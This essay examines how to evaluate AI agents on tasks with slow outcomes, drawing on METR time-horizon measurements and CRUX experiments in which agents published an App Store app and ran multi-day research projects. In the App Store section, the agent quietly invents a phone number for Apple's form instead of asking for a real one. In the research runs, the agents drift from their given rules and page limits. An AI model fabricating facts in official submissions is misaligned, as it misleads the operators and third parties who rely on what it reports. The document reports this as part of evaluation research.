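# Evaluating AI agents on tasks whose outcomes take days or weeks to arrive

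## What makes slow outcomes hard to evaluate

To evaluate an AI agent, an evaluator gives it a task and scores the result. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on a computer and see the results. On a coding task, the evaluator can get a score within minutes because a program can test the code. Other tasks end in an event that nobody can hurry, such as an app store's decision, a customer's reply or a month of sales. The evaluator then learns whether the agent succeeded only days or weeks after the agent did most of the work.

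Publishing a phone app is one example of a task with a slow outcome. The agent writes the app, fills in the store's forms, submits everything and waits for a reviewer to approve or refuse it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an agent this task with Apple's App Store in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. The agent took about 45 minutes to submit the app, and Apple took another 10 days to decide.

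During a wait like that, the model runs only at intervals, when its scaffold starts it to check the review status. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and schedule. One attempt by an agent at one task is a run. Evaluators usually want several runs per task, since the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. They also want many tasks, since success with one breathing-exercise app is little evidence about apps in general. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets evaluators compare agents.

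### Four durations

How long did the app task take? Ten days is a correct answer, and so is 45 minutes.

Wall-clock time is the real time from the start of a run to its end, including waiting. Working time counts only the time the agent spends thinking or acting. For the app, working time was 45 minutes up to submission, plus the time the agent spent on status checks afterwards. Excluding those checks, wall-clock time was about 320 times working time.

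Studies of people sometimes also distinguish active time from calendar time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of "active human time" to speed up a training script using one of two AI models (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). People with the newer model needed about 4.4 active hours to match what the older model's users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up in active time. The speed-up in calendar time could be larger or smaller.

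Human task time is how long a skilled person would work on the task. Evaluators use it to measure difficulty, and it doesn't depend on which agent attempts the task. It differs from the agent's working time even when the agent has nothing to wait for. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

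Simulated time is the time on a test environment's clock, which can run faster than real time or jump. A mock app store could date its verdict ten days after submission when only one second of real time has passed. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses such an environment to test agents on watching and waiting. The agent must monitor imitation websites for, say, a new job advertisement or a particular share price. By default the scripted events play out within ten minutes, and a speed setting can stretch the same script to 40 minutes or longer.

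### What a 16-hour time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time.

To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, falling back on expert estimates where it lacks reliable timings. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

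p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where t is human task time, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and a and b are numbers that the fit supplies for each agent. The chance is one half where b ln t equals a, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). It summarises a scatter of results and guarantees nothing about a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

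The formula has no term for waiting time. Suppose a task takes one hour of work and one week of waiting. If an evaluator enters it as a one-hour task, the formula predicts that an agent with a 16-hour horizon will very likely succeed. But METR fitted the curve to self-contained tasks that a program can score, so the prediction covers only the hour of work. Entering the task as 169 hours would place it among the hardest in any suite, although it involves little work for a person. Either way, a 16-hour horizon doesn't directly measure whether the agent checks at sensible intervals, keeps track of what it did on the first day, or reacts well when the answer comes.

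Skill on quick tasks may carry over imperfectly to slow ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. It also reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks of METR's original suite. Real tasks are messier as well as slower, though, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Performance also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which is relevant to any task that involves clicking through a store's forms.

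Horizons have become hard to measure. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, and Maldaner and colleagues put the 2026 frontier at "more than 16 hours". Sixteen hours is probably the point where that suite ran short of hard tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer.

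Part of the difficulty is that measuring how long people take on a task is expensive, even when the task involves no waiting. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could become anything from 7 to 37 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

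Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an agent than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Counting idle days as well as working time would make the measure even less reliable.

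### The arithmetic of waiting

A modest benchmark of 50 tasks, with five runs of each and a seven-day wait in every run, takes 1,750 agent-days (50 × 5 × 7), or nearly five years if the runs happen one after another. If each run involves an hour of work, the agents work for 250 of those 42,000 hours, or 0.6% of the time.

Computers can host many runs at once, so evaluators would run all 250 in parallel rather than in sequence, which cuts the calendar time to seven days. Adding more machines can't reduce it further, because every run includes the wait for its outcome.

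Suppose each pass takes seven days to reach its outcomes, and three times the evaluators find a bug, fix it and run everything again. The four passes take 4 × 7 = 28 days, not counting the repairs. If the evaluators first tune the scaffold on a small practice set, as METR does, and wait for those outcomes too, the total becomes 35 days.

If the agent crashes in its first minute, the evaluators know within the hour and can start again. A bug in what happens after the wait can set the evaluation back a week. It might be in the code that wakes the agent, the message that carries the verdict, or the program that scores the result. A rehearsal that stops at the point of submission tests none of these, and Kapoor and colleagues stopped theirs there to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

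Three repeats is a reasonable assumption. METR's standard measurement takes about 1,000 runs, which in theory need about a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, partly because METR has to set up access, check runs for cheating, and restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing. A full restart takes about a day on a suite of quick tasks, but a week on the imagined benchmark.

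### The time before a release

These numbers matter most before a developer releases a model, when a result can still affect the decision. In September 2026, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API for 10 business days, or about two weeks, and used five tasks for its capability testing. That is enough time for one 10-day app review, or for two runs of a benchmark with a seven-day wait, with no time between the runs to fix anything. Access also has to last until the outcome arrives, because the agent may have to respond to it, so a seven-day task that starts partway through the second week can't be completed.

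Governments may get more time. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes a June 2026 US executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Even the full 30 days would leave only two days beyond the example's 28 to set up access, choose a scaffold, repair three bugs and analyse 250 runs.

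A tester with the full 30 days could still learn a good deal about outcomes that take a day or two, because four passes would take only about a week. If the outcome is a month of sales, even one pass would take all 30 days.

Benchmark designers have mostly avoided tasks with slow outcomes. METR's *Desiderata*, a guide for task writers, recommends tasks that take a human six to eight hours and depend little on online services.

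### Money, accounts and replaced models

An agent that keeps checking for a result spends money while nothing happens. In the App Store run, the work cost about $25 and the checking about $975. At that rate, the 250 runs of the imagined benchmark would cost $250,000, only $6,250 of it for the work. Kapoor and colleagues think that changes to the scaffold could cut the cost by a factor of ten, which would bring the total to about $25,000. Even so, they doubt it is feasible to repeat experiments on this scale hundreds of times, and they recommend using such tests to find out what an agent can do at its best, which takes only a few runs.

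The 250 attempts also can't always run in parallel, because many slow tasks need a seller's account, a shop or a laboratory instrument that allows only one attempt at a time. With one account per task, the five runs of each task have to happen one after another, so a single pass takes 35 days instead of seven. The later runs are also not quite the same test, because the store or the customer may remember the earlier ones. Extra accounts would shorten the wait where the rules permit them.

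Developers keep releasing models while slow evaluations run. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five. A 28-day evaluation takes more than a third of that interval. An evaluation with a month-long outcome and three repeats takes 120 days and ends well after the successor's release. Such late results still have some value, for instance as a point on a trend, but they no longer describe the model people are using. METR has trouble keeping up even with tasks that involve no long wait. In mid-2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measured horizon.

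### Ways of coping

Evaluators have six ways to deal with the wait. The simplest is to run the task in the real world for as long as it takes. If the agent has nothing to do in the meantime, they can use a simulated clock that jumps to the next event. They can also shorten the wait, so that a reply that would take a week comes within the hour. They can build a simulated world in which decisions have delayed consequences, such as a shop where this week's prices affect next week's sales. If they have a record of real events, they can replay it in order to an agent that does not know what comes next. Or they can score the work before the outcome arrives, using an early measurement that tends to correlate with the final result.

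## Deciding what the wait is meant to test

Five of the six methods alter the wait or cut it off, so the evaluator first has to decide whether the wait makes the task harder or only delays the outcome. If waiting well is part of the difficulty, removing the wait produces a different and usually easier task.

Whether to keep the wait in an evaluation depends on what the evaluator wants to claim afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating which capability an evaluation measures and what follows from a success. In their App Store test, they wanted to know whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, with its certificates, privacy policy and compliance forms. The ten-day wait added little to that test. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can look after a business unattended for ten days would have good reason to keep the wait.

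Two agents may do equally well on quick tasks while one of them handles waits badly, perhaps because it checks too rarely or loses its notes. A test meant to tell them apart has to keep the wait in some form.

### Five kinds of wait

In the simplest kind of wait, such as app review, the agent has nothing to do until a decision comes. It knows that an answer is coming and where it will appear, and finding out an hour late does no harm. Evaluators who remove this wait lose little except evidence about how the agent behaves while idle. Partway through Apple's review, the agent that Kapoor and colleagues tested handed its status checks to subagents, which are helper agents with narrower jobs, and switched to shorter daily memory files. Nobody had told it to, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. But Apple raised no substantive objections, so ten days of real waiting gave no evidence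 about how the agent would handle a rejection. The researchers could have gotten some evidence of that from a mock reviewer that rejected the app after one second.

Watching for an event is harder, because the agent doesn't know whether or when it will happen. An agent guarding a company's network has to choose how often to look, distinguish an intruder from an employee who has mistyped a password, and notice the intruder while there is still time to act. The evaluation tests none of this if the evaluator moves the clock straight to the attack, because the agent can infer from the jump that something has happened.

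In a third kind of wait, the agent has to act and learn from delayed feedback. A shop's agent raises a price on Monday and sees the change in sales by the weekend, but the weather and a public holiday have also affected sales. It has to work out which of its actions caused which result, and hold off from further changes until it has enough evidence. With instant feedback, it could try one price after another. If the evaluator scores only the first price, the test covers only the agent's opening guess. Splitting the task into separate short attempts also misses some of what the agent can do. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks from ByteDance's research group, found that agents did better with one continuous run than with independent restarts.

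Sometimes the difficulty is keeping plans and records intact over a gap. Suppose an agent sets up a plant-growth experiment in March and returns to it in May. A language model remembers nothing between calls except what its scaffold passes back to it, so the agent depends on its own notes. The App Store agent couldn't find credentials it had received earlier and had to ask for help, which was the only avoidable intervention in the run. Such problems arise mainly because the scaffold drops or summarises old text and the world changes in the meantime, not because time passes. An evaluator can therefore recreate much of the difficulty in minutes by restarting the agent with only its notes and changing a few things in its environment. Moving the clock forward two months while the agent can still see the whole conversation would barely test its ability to handle a gap.

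Last, a wait can test whether an agent can meet a deadline. For example, an agent must submit a bid by noon on Friday, and a supplier takes two days to send a quote. The agent has to request the quote early and decide when to stop waiting and submit what it has. If the quote arrived immediately, the order of the agent's steps would hardly matter. In a simulation, the difficulty also depends on the clock rule, which sets when simulated time moves and is chosen by the evaluator. If the clock stops while the agent thinks, the agent can think for as long as it likes without using any of the time before the deadline.

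In the ratings below, "good" means a method can preserve what makes the wait hard, "partial" means it preserves some of that difficulty, and "poor" means it loses most of it.

| Kind of wait | Real time | Skip idle time | Shorten the wait | Simulated world | Replay | Early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do until a decision comes | Good, but slow | Good | Good | Good, but rarely necessary | Partial | Good, if an early measure predicts the decision |
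| Watching for an event | Good | Poor | Partial | Good, if it has quiet stretches | Good | Poor |
| Acting and learning from delayed feedback | Good | Poor on its own | Partial | Good, if the feedback is realistic | Poor | Poor |
| Keeping plans and records over a gap | Good | Good, if the agent keeps only its notes | Good, on the same condition | Good, on the same condition | Partial | Poor |
| Meeting a deadline | Good | Partial | Partial | Good, if thinking uses up time | Partial | Poor |

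Replaying recorded events works well for tasks where the agent only watches, since watching doesn't change what happens next. Tasks with delayed feedback are harder to test this way because the record only has results for actions someone took. An early score can cover what the agent did before the wait, but not what it does during or after it.

### A week-long advertising trial

Suppose a small shop gives an agent $700 and seven days to find out which of two adverts brings in more orders and to move spending towards the better one. A person might need about four hours of the 168-hour week to do this: two hours to set it up, ten minutes a day to check it and an hour to write up the result.

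The evaluator first decides what the test should show about the agent. If the aim is to show that it can write adverts and set up a week-long campaign, the evaluator can stop on the first day and score the adverts, because the remaining days don't test those skills. The evaluator needs the full week, or a good imitation of it, to show that the agent can run a trial and learn from the results.

The trial contains all five kinds of wait: the advertising platform has to approve the adverts, orders then come in slowly, a link may break on Wednesday, the agent has to know on day six what it changed on day two, and the money and the week run out together. Approval is only a delay here, so the evaluator can start with adverts that the platform has already approved. The slow arrival of orders matters most, as some arithmetic shows.

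Suppose a click costs $1, the agent splits $100 a day evenly between two adverts, and 4% of clicks on one lead to an order, against 6% on the other. After one day each advert has had 50 clicks and the expected orders are two and three, numbers so small that the worse advert is ahead about a quarter of the time. After a week each has had 350 clicks, and the worse advert is ahead only about a tenth of the time. An agent that puts everything on the leader after the first day will choose the worse advert much more often than one that waits the week, and a test without the week-long wait can't tell the two agents apart. Even the patient agent chooses wrongly in about one run in ten, so the evaluator should also score how the agent reached its decision.

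The evaluator still has to choose a method. A simulated clock alone is no use because it doesn't simulate the customers. Replaying last month's trial works only if the agent has to use last month's adverts. The evaluator could shorten the real wait by spending the $700 in one day, which gives a compression factor of seven (the real wait divided by the wait in the test). That buys the same 700 clicks, but they all fall on one day of the week, and the agent no longer has to carry its records from day to day. A simulated market can supply many cheap weeks if its customers are as slow and erratic as real ones. A reasonable plan is to use the simulated market for most runs and pay for a few real weeks as a check. Five real runs would cost $3,500 in advertising, and would take seven days if they could run at the same time on separate accounts.

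### How task-writing rules filter out slow tasks

Few benchmark builders would accept this trial. METR's old guide for task writers shows how ordinary, sensible rules exclude it. The guide was part of a programme that paid outsiders $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task they submitted. The programme stopped taking submissions in November 2024, according to METR's *Introduction* to it.

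METR set a target of six to eight hours and an absolute limit of about 40. These were hours of work, so the advertising trial is well under the limit. But METR also wanted a task to behave the same way on every run, and an advertising audience changes from week to week. To limit reliance on online services, METR suggested running a copy of the service on the task's own machine where possible. It also preferred tasks that didn't need people to simulate part of the environment, though it would make an exception for an especially good task. None of these rules covers waiting. METR's *Specification* template had a line for human time and cost, but none for how long the outcome takes to arrive. METR paid by the hour of professional work, so a week's wait would presumably have earned the task writer nothing.

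The guide's examples of better tasks had the same effect. METR suggested replacing "train a 10-billion-parameter language model from scratch" with adapting an existing model to consumer hardware, because of the computing infrastructure the original task needed. It also suggested replacing a task about persuading a pretend victim to send Bitcoin with one about building a phishing website, because somebody would have to play the victim in every run. The first change also removed the wait for a long training run, and the second removed the wait for another person's replies.

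The clearest example is a task that began as "monitor a large enterprise computer network and detect a cyberattack". METR objected that this needed a complicated setup with many virtual machines. In its improved version, the agent gets finished logs and has to work out when and how an attack happened. This still tests diagnosis, because the agent has to find the relevant lines among many irrelevant ones, connect them and explain how the intruder got in.

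The rewritten task no longer tests vigilance, because the agent doesn't have to keep looking through quiet days. It doesn't test for false alarms either, because the agent knows from the question that an attack took place. Suppose attacks happen on one day in a hundred, and an agent flags 95% of attack days and 5% of quiet ones. Over 100 days it raises about six alarms, five of them false, yet the same agent would score 95% on a test where every log contains an attack.

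The log version also removes the need to act in time. On a live network, the agent sees only what has happened so far and must decide whether to disconnect a machine while the evidence is still ambiguous. In a finished log, it can use Thursday's theft to interpret Monday's odd login. The log version is harder in one way, because the agent can't query a running machine and has only what was recorded. Overall, though, a good score on the logs is likely to overstate how well an agent would guard the network. An evaluator could restore the false alarms and the uncertainty by adding logs without attacks and revealing the entries in order, but a recorded attacker still wouldn't react when the agent disconnected a machine.

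### What task builders do now

The old guide still has some influence. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced an enlarged task suite in January, cites the guide as one of the places where METR described its principles for choosing tasks. It also acknowledges that METR updated the suite without rigid selection criteria. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a note by a lead author of the original time-horizon paper, adds that none of the tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person.

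Other builders have explicitly excluded slow work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on freelance projects of the kind that clients post on the marketplace Upwork. They kept 43 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. They excluded "work that requires waiting to evaluate", giving search engine optimisation as the example. Search engine optimisation means getting a website to appear higher in search results. Like the advertising trial, it involves making changes and then waiting to see how the public responds. They also excluded work that needed physical labour or didn't suit their grading platform, so the waiting rule accounts for only some of the 21 excluded categories.

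Upwork chose only simple, well-defined jobs for its agent index, but some of them had lasted more than 100 days. A benchmark can therefore include a long project without including the wait, if graders judge only the finished product.

*EdgeBench* shows that benchmark tasks can now be much longer. Its 134 tasks represent 57 hours of expert effort on average and up to 320, and each agent works for at least 12 hours. The agent can test its work locally at any time, but it gets an official score only by submitting to a separate judge, which can impose cooldowns between submissions. On tasks with slow grading, the agent can keep working while it waits for the score. This brings back some delayed feedback, but only the kind that a computer can generate, not the kind that depends on a customer's decision.

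### Does leaving out slow tasks inflate the headline?

The time horizon is most open to this criticism because so many people quote it. Leaving out tasks with slow results would inflate it if agents do worse on them than on tasks with quick results that need the same hours of human work.

There are good reasons to think they do. The task suite behind the original horizon figures consists mostly of what *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* calls static environments, which don't change much unless the agent acts on them, so it leaves out most tasks that involve watching for changes or waiting for feedback. Tasks that a program can score are also the easiest to train models on. In a note in METR's collection, the lead author concludes that to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, you would essentially have to build more realistic training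 settings than the labs do, which is hard.

The choice of tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to about 3.6 hours, while its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the uncertainty from the mix of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction.

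*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* provides the closest thing to direct evidence in its analysis of "messiness". Three people labelled the longer tasks for 16 features that make real work awkward, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or an effect whose cause is hard to identify. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each extra feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower, relative to the rate expected from the task's length.

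By a rough count, the advertising trial has seven of these features. It comes from real life, has a limited budget, can't easily be restarted, allows costly mistakes, takes place in a changing market, makes causes hard to identify and requires the agent to gather information. That is 3.8 more features than average, which at eight points each implies a success rate about 30 points lower than on a typical task of the same length. If other slow tasks are similar, a suite that included them would produce a noticeably shorter horizon.

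That estimate is weak, however. None of the 16 features is a wait, and the definition of real-time coordination excludes monitoring a single training run. The researchers also chose features they expected to be hard for the models of the time, so they warn that the penalty may not carry over to much later models. Messiness doesn't always lower success rates, either. When the researchers scrambled the file names in one search task, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. Overall, messiness seems to lower performance without slowing improvement. For tasks under an hour long, success rates on both messy and clean ones rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

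A more recent analysis, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, found even less. The researcher had GPT-5.4 grade METR's tasks on about 25 properties, such as how easily an agent can check its own score, and compared the grades with the results of four recent models. Almost none of the properties explained which tasks were unexpectedly hard. The researcher suspects that differences would be clearer outside METR's suite, where tasks vary more.

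Defenders of the time horizon can reply that it was never meant to cover slow tasks. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economic work and says that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR also limits where it applies the measure. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) drops a benchmark from the main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own suite the figure is about 1.8. A collection of slow tasks might well fail this check, because the four hours of work that an advertising trial takes are a poor measure of its difficulty. If it did, slow tasks would have no meaningful horizon for the published one to overstate.

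This reply is right about what METR measured, but it doesn't help people who read "16 hours" as describing work in general. Kapoor and colleagues note that industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts have widely cited METR's graph as evidence of rapid capability growth. For those readers, leaving out slow tasks causes distortion, meaning here the difference between an agent's test score and what it would achieve in real time.

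The distortion probably also depends on the kind of wait. The App Store agent completed a task with a ten-day wait and needed only one avoidable intervention, so leaving out tasks that merely wait for a decision may inflate the headline figure very little. The effect is likely to be larger for watching and for delayed feedback, where the agent needs skill to handle the wait itself. Evaluators can't calculate the distortion from METR's existing results, because the suite lacks the slow tasks needed for the comparison. They would have to match slow and quick tasks by hours of human work and run the same agents on both, with at least some of the waits at full length.

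## Running the task in real time

Running a test in real time avoids the distortion caused by altering the wait, but the evaluator has to keep the agent, its accounts and its budget in working order for days, mostly with nobody watching.

The App Store test by Kapoor and colleagues is the most fully described example. It was the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a group of 17 researchers who plan to run regular "open-world evaluations", their term for tests of agents on long, messy tasks in real settings.

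### Preparing the run

Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model usage fees, twice the fees the agent later incurred building and submitting the app. The researchers gave the agent a virtual Mac, an Apple developer account, a Gmail account for correspondence with Apple, and a GitHub account where it could store code and host the app's privacy policy. The agent had administrator rights on the Mac and could see the screen and control the mouse, while the virtual machine kept it from accessing anything else.

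The scaffold must be able to pause the agent and wake it later. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for long-running tasks, which wakes the agent at fixed intervals. Whatever the agent will need after the wait must be in files that survive a restart: what it submitted, where it keeps its credentials, and what it plans to do if the submission is rejected.

Two dry runs exposed many bugs in the scaffold and showed how the agent handles a Mac's security prompts. When a command hung waiting for permission, the agent took a screenshot, found the "Allow" button and clicked it with a simulated mouse. Both dry runs stopped before submission, but evaluators could also rehearse the wait without involving Apple. They could kill the agent's process once during the night to see whether it carries on from its notes, then send it a fake verdict the next morning.

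Evaluators also need to set rules for human help before the run starts. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. They let it hand over some obstacles without penalty, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, because they worried that it might otherwise avoid asking for help even when it should. Telling an agent that it is being tested can change its behaviour, but the researchers argue that this matters less for a test of ability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knew about the test. Staff checked once a day whether the agent had silently stalled. The researchers recommend recording when, why and how anyone steps in.

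A single cap on total spending can cut an agent off before the outcome arrives. With a cap of $500, the App Store agent would have run out of money before Apple decided, so it couldn't have read the decision or responded to it. It is safer to limit spending per day of waiting and to reserve some money for the response.

### Ten days in Apple's queue

The agent submitted its breathing-exercise app after 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run succeeded by the main criterion, which was whether the app reached the store.

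Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and the screenshot on its store page had formatting errors. Apple's approval is therefore a coarse measure of quality, and an evaluator who cares about quality has to grade the app separately.

Staff stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or to their own setup:

- Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, so a person had to approve two-factor authentication.
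- The agent needed someone to log in to the developer account.
- OpenClaw's background process crashed, and someone had to restart it.
- Staff told the agent to get their approval before releasing the app, as Apple's policy requires.

The fifth, over the lost credentials, was the agent's own fault, because it still had a working key to Apple's system but had lost track of it. When it asked for help, a team member suggested reusing the credentials and offered to handle the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its notes, found the other key in a hidden folder, and used that to resume monitoring without signing in.

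Whether the agent needed help once or five times depends on the claim being made. The researchers call the crash an infrastructure failure and say this was a judgement call. That choice is fair if the question is what Claude Opus 4.6 can do. Someone who wants to leave the whole system unattended for ten days would have to count the crash too, because the agent would have stayed down without a restart.

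Nobody noticed the agent's other error during the run, so nobody intervened. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent entered a plausible one from the range reserved for fiction instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers found the made-up number only when they reviewed the logs. They suspect their own rule encouraged the error, since the agent had been told that unnecessary questions would count against it. An evaluator could reduce that incentive by letting the agent ask without penalty for facts that only a person can supply, and by counting an invented fact as a failure.

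### What the checking cost

The researchers set the scaffold to wake the agent every five minutes, or 2,880 times over ten days. The $975 spent during the wait comes to about 34 cents per check. At OpenClaw's default interval of 30 minutes, the agent would have made 480 checks, costing about $163 if the price per check had stayed the same. It would have learned of the verdict about 15 minutes late on average instead of two and a half, which hardly matters after ten days.

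At first, the agent reread its whole accumulated context at every check, which cost $2.92 per check, or $35 an hour at 12 checks an hour. After it switched to subagents and shorter notes, each check cost 25 cents, or $3 an hour.

The average of 34 cents hides this change because most of the checks were cheap ones. Suppose the cost fell in a single step after h hours. Then

35h + 3(240 − h) = 975

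which gives h ≈ 8. The first eight hours would have cost about $280, and the other 232 about $696. The real cost probably moved less abruptly, but the change clearly saved a lot of money. Ten days at $35 an hour would have cost $8,400.

The $163 estimate for half-hourly checks therefore depends on what prompted the agent to switch to a cheaper method. If it had still switched after eight hours, the estimate would hold. If it had switched only after 96 expensive checks, as before, the wait would have cost about $376. If the lower hourly cost had meant that it never switched, 480 checks at $2.92 would have cost $1,400, more than the researchers paid for six times as many checks. An evaluator who wants a predictable bill should set the method in the scaffold, which can hand each check to a subagent from the start or wake the agent only when a message arrives.

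### Which findings needed ten real days

If the researchers had instead built an imitation App Store that approved every app after one second, they would have saved ten days and nearly all of the money, and still learned some of the same things.

| Finding | Would the imitation store have revealed it? |
|---|---|
| The agent can build an app and complete the forms for about $25 | Yes, if the forms are faithful copies |
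| The agent invents a phone number | Yes, if the form asks for one |
| Apple approves the app despite the false number and visible defects | No |
| Apple's security dialogs block the agent's clicks | Only if the builder knew to copy them |
| The agent loses track of its credentials | Probably not |
| The scaffold crashes | Probably not |
| Checking costs 39 times as much as the work | No |
| The agent finds a cheaper way to check | No |

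The approval of a defective app and the blocked clicks depended on dealing with the real Apple, and both would have appeared even if Apple had answered within an hour. The last four findings depended on the length of the run.

Apple raised no objections, so the run didn't test how the agent handles a rejection. An imitation store can reject an app on demand, but an evaluator using the real store has to wait for a rejection to happen. If reviewers turned down a quarter of such apps, ten runs at about $1,000 each would produce two or three rejections. Each rejection would also lead to another review. If that took as long as the first, the run would last 20 days, so the evaluator has to budget time for more than one review.

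### Six days of AI research

In the second CRUX experiment, published in August 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the main research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent had six days of wall-clock time, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for rented processors. The papers' own authors graded the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading conference, and rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six.

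These agents spent most of their six days working, with some waits for experiments to finish and for reviews from outside AI tools. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about idle waiting, but much more about deadlines and keeping instructions in mind over several days.

The agents used their time badly. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had again recommended rejection. Both could check the clock and their budgets, and according to the logs they often did, yet both finished having spent less than half of their model budget. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

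When the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent made the opposite mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. A test that stopped after the first day would have shown the agent working hard but missed that it ran out of money early.

The agents also acknowledged the rules about exploration early on but later ignored them. Both final papers exceeded a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. The researchers attributed these failures largely to compaction, in which the scaffold summarises older text to make room for new text and details get lost. An agent that has to remember a customer's instructions through a three-week wait could have the same problem, especially if it does other work in the meantime.

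Kirgis and colleagues argue that the six-day limit was not the main problem, even though the original authors spent months on their papers. They say that the agents didn't use all the time they had, and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments and data rather than the amount. A 24-hour extension also provided a small test of whether more time would help. The researchers added it to the first deadline of 120 hours because the agents had listed what they would do with more time. One agent spent part of the extra day on a nine-hour experiment that failed, and both papers still fell short.

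The one-day extension was one of three interventions, along with a repair to the scaffold and a request to rewrite both papers more readably. Only the repair dealt with an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test. The graders rejected the papers despite this help, which strengthens the finding. If they had accepted the papers, a critic could have attributed part of the success to the extra day and the rewrite.

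Real-time runs can also go better than experts expect. In the experiment described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the agents handled all of the engineering, including rented machines that kept crashing, and the only technical fault that needed a person was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Beforehand, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Establishing what the agents had done took much longer than six days, with the team spending over a hundred hours analysing the logs.

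### Crashes and lost state

The OpenClaw bug is the best available evidence on how repeated crashes affect a long run. The scaffold mishandled a security signature that Anthropic attaches to the model's reasoning, which crashed the session. Kirgis and colleagues patched the scaffold so that each crash started a new session with a short description of the error and directions to the project files. The agent kept its files but lost the context it had built up. This happened 14 times in one run (about once every ten hours) and five times in the other (about once every 29 hours).

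The researchers doubt that the resets affected the outcome, because the two runs had similar failures and produced papers of similar quality. This is weak evidence, because the runs tackled different questions and both papers scored so low that a difference would have been hard to detect.

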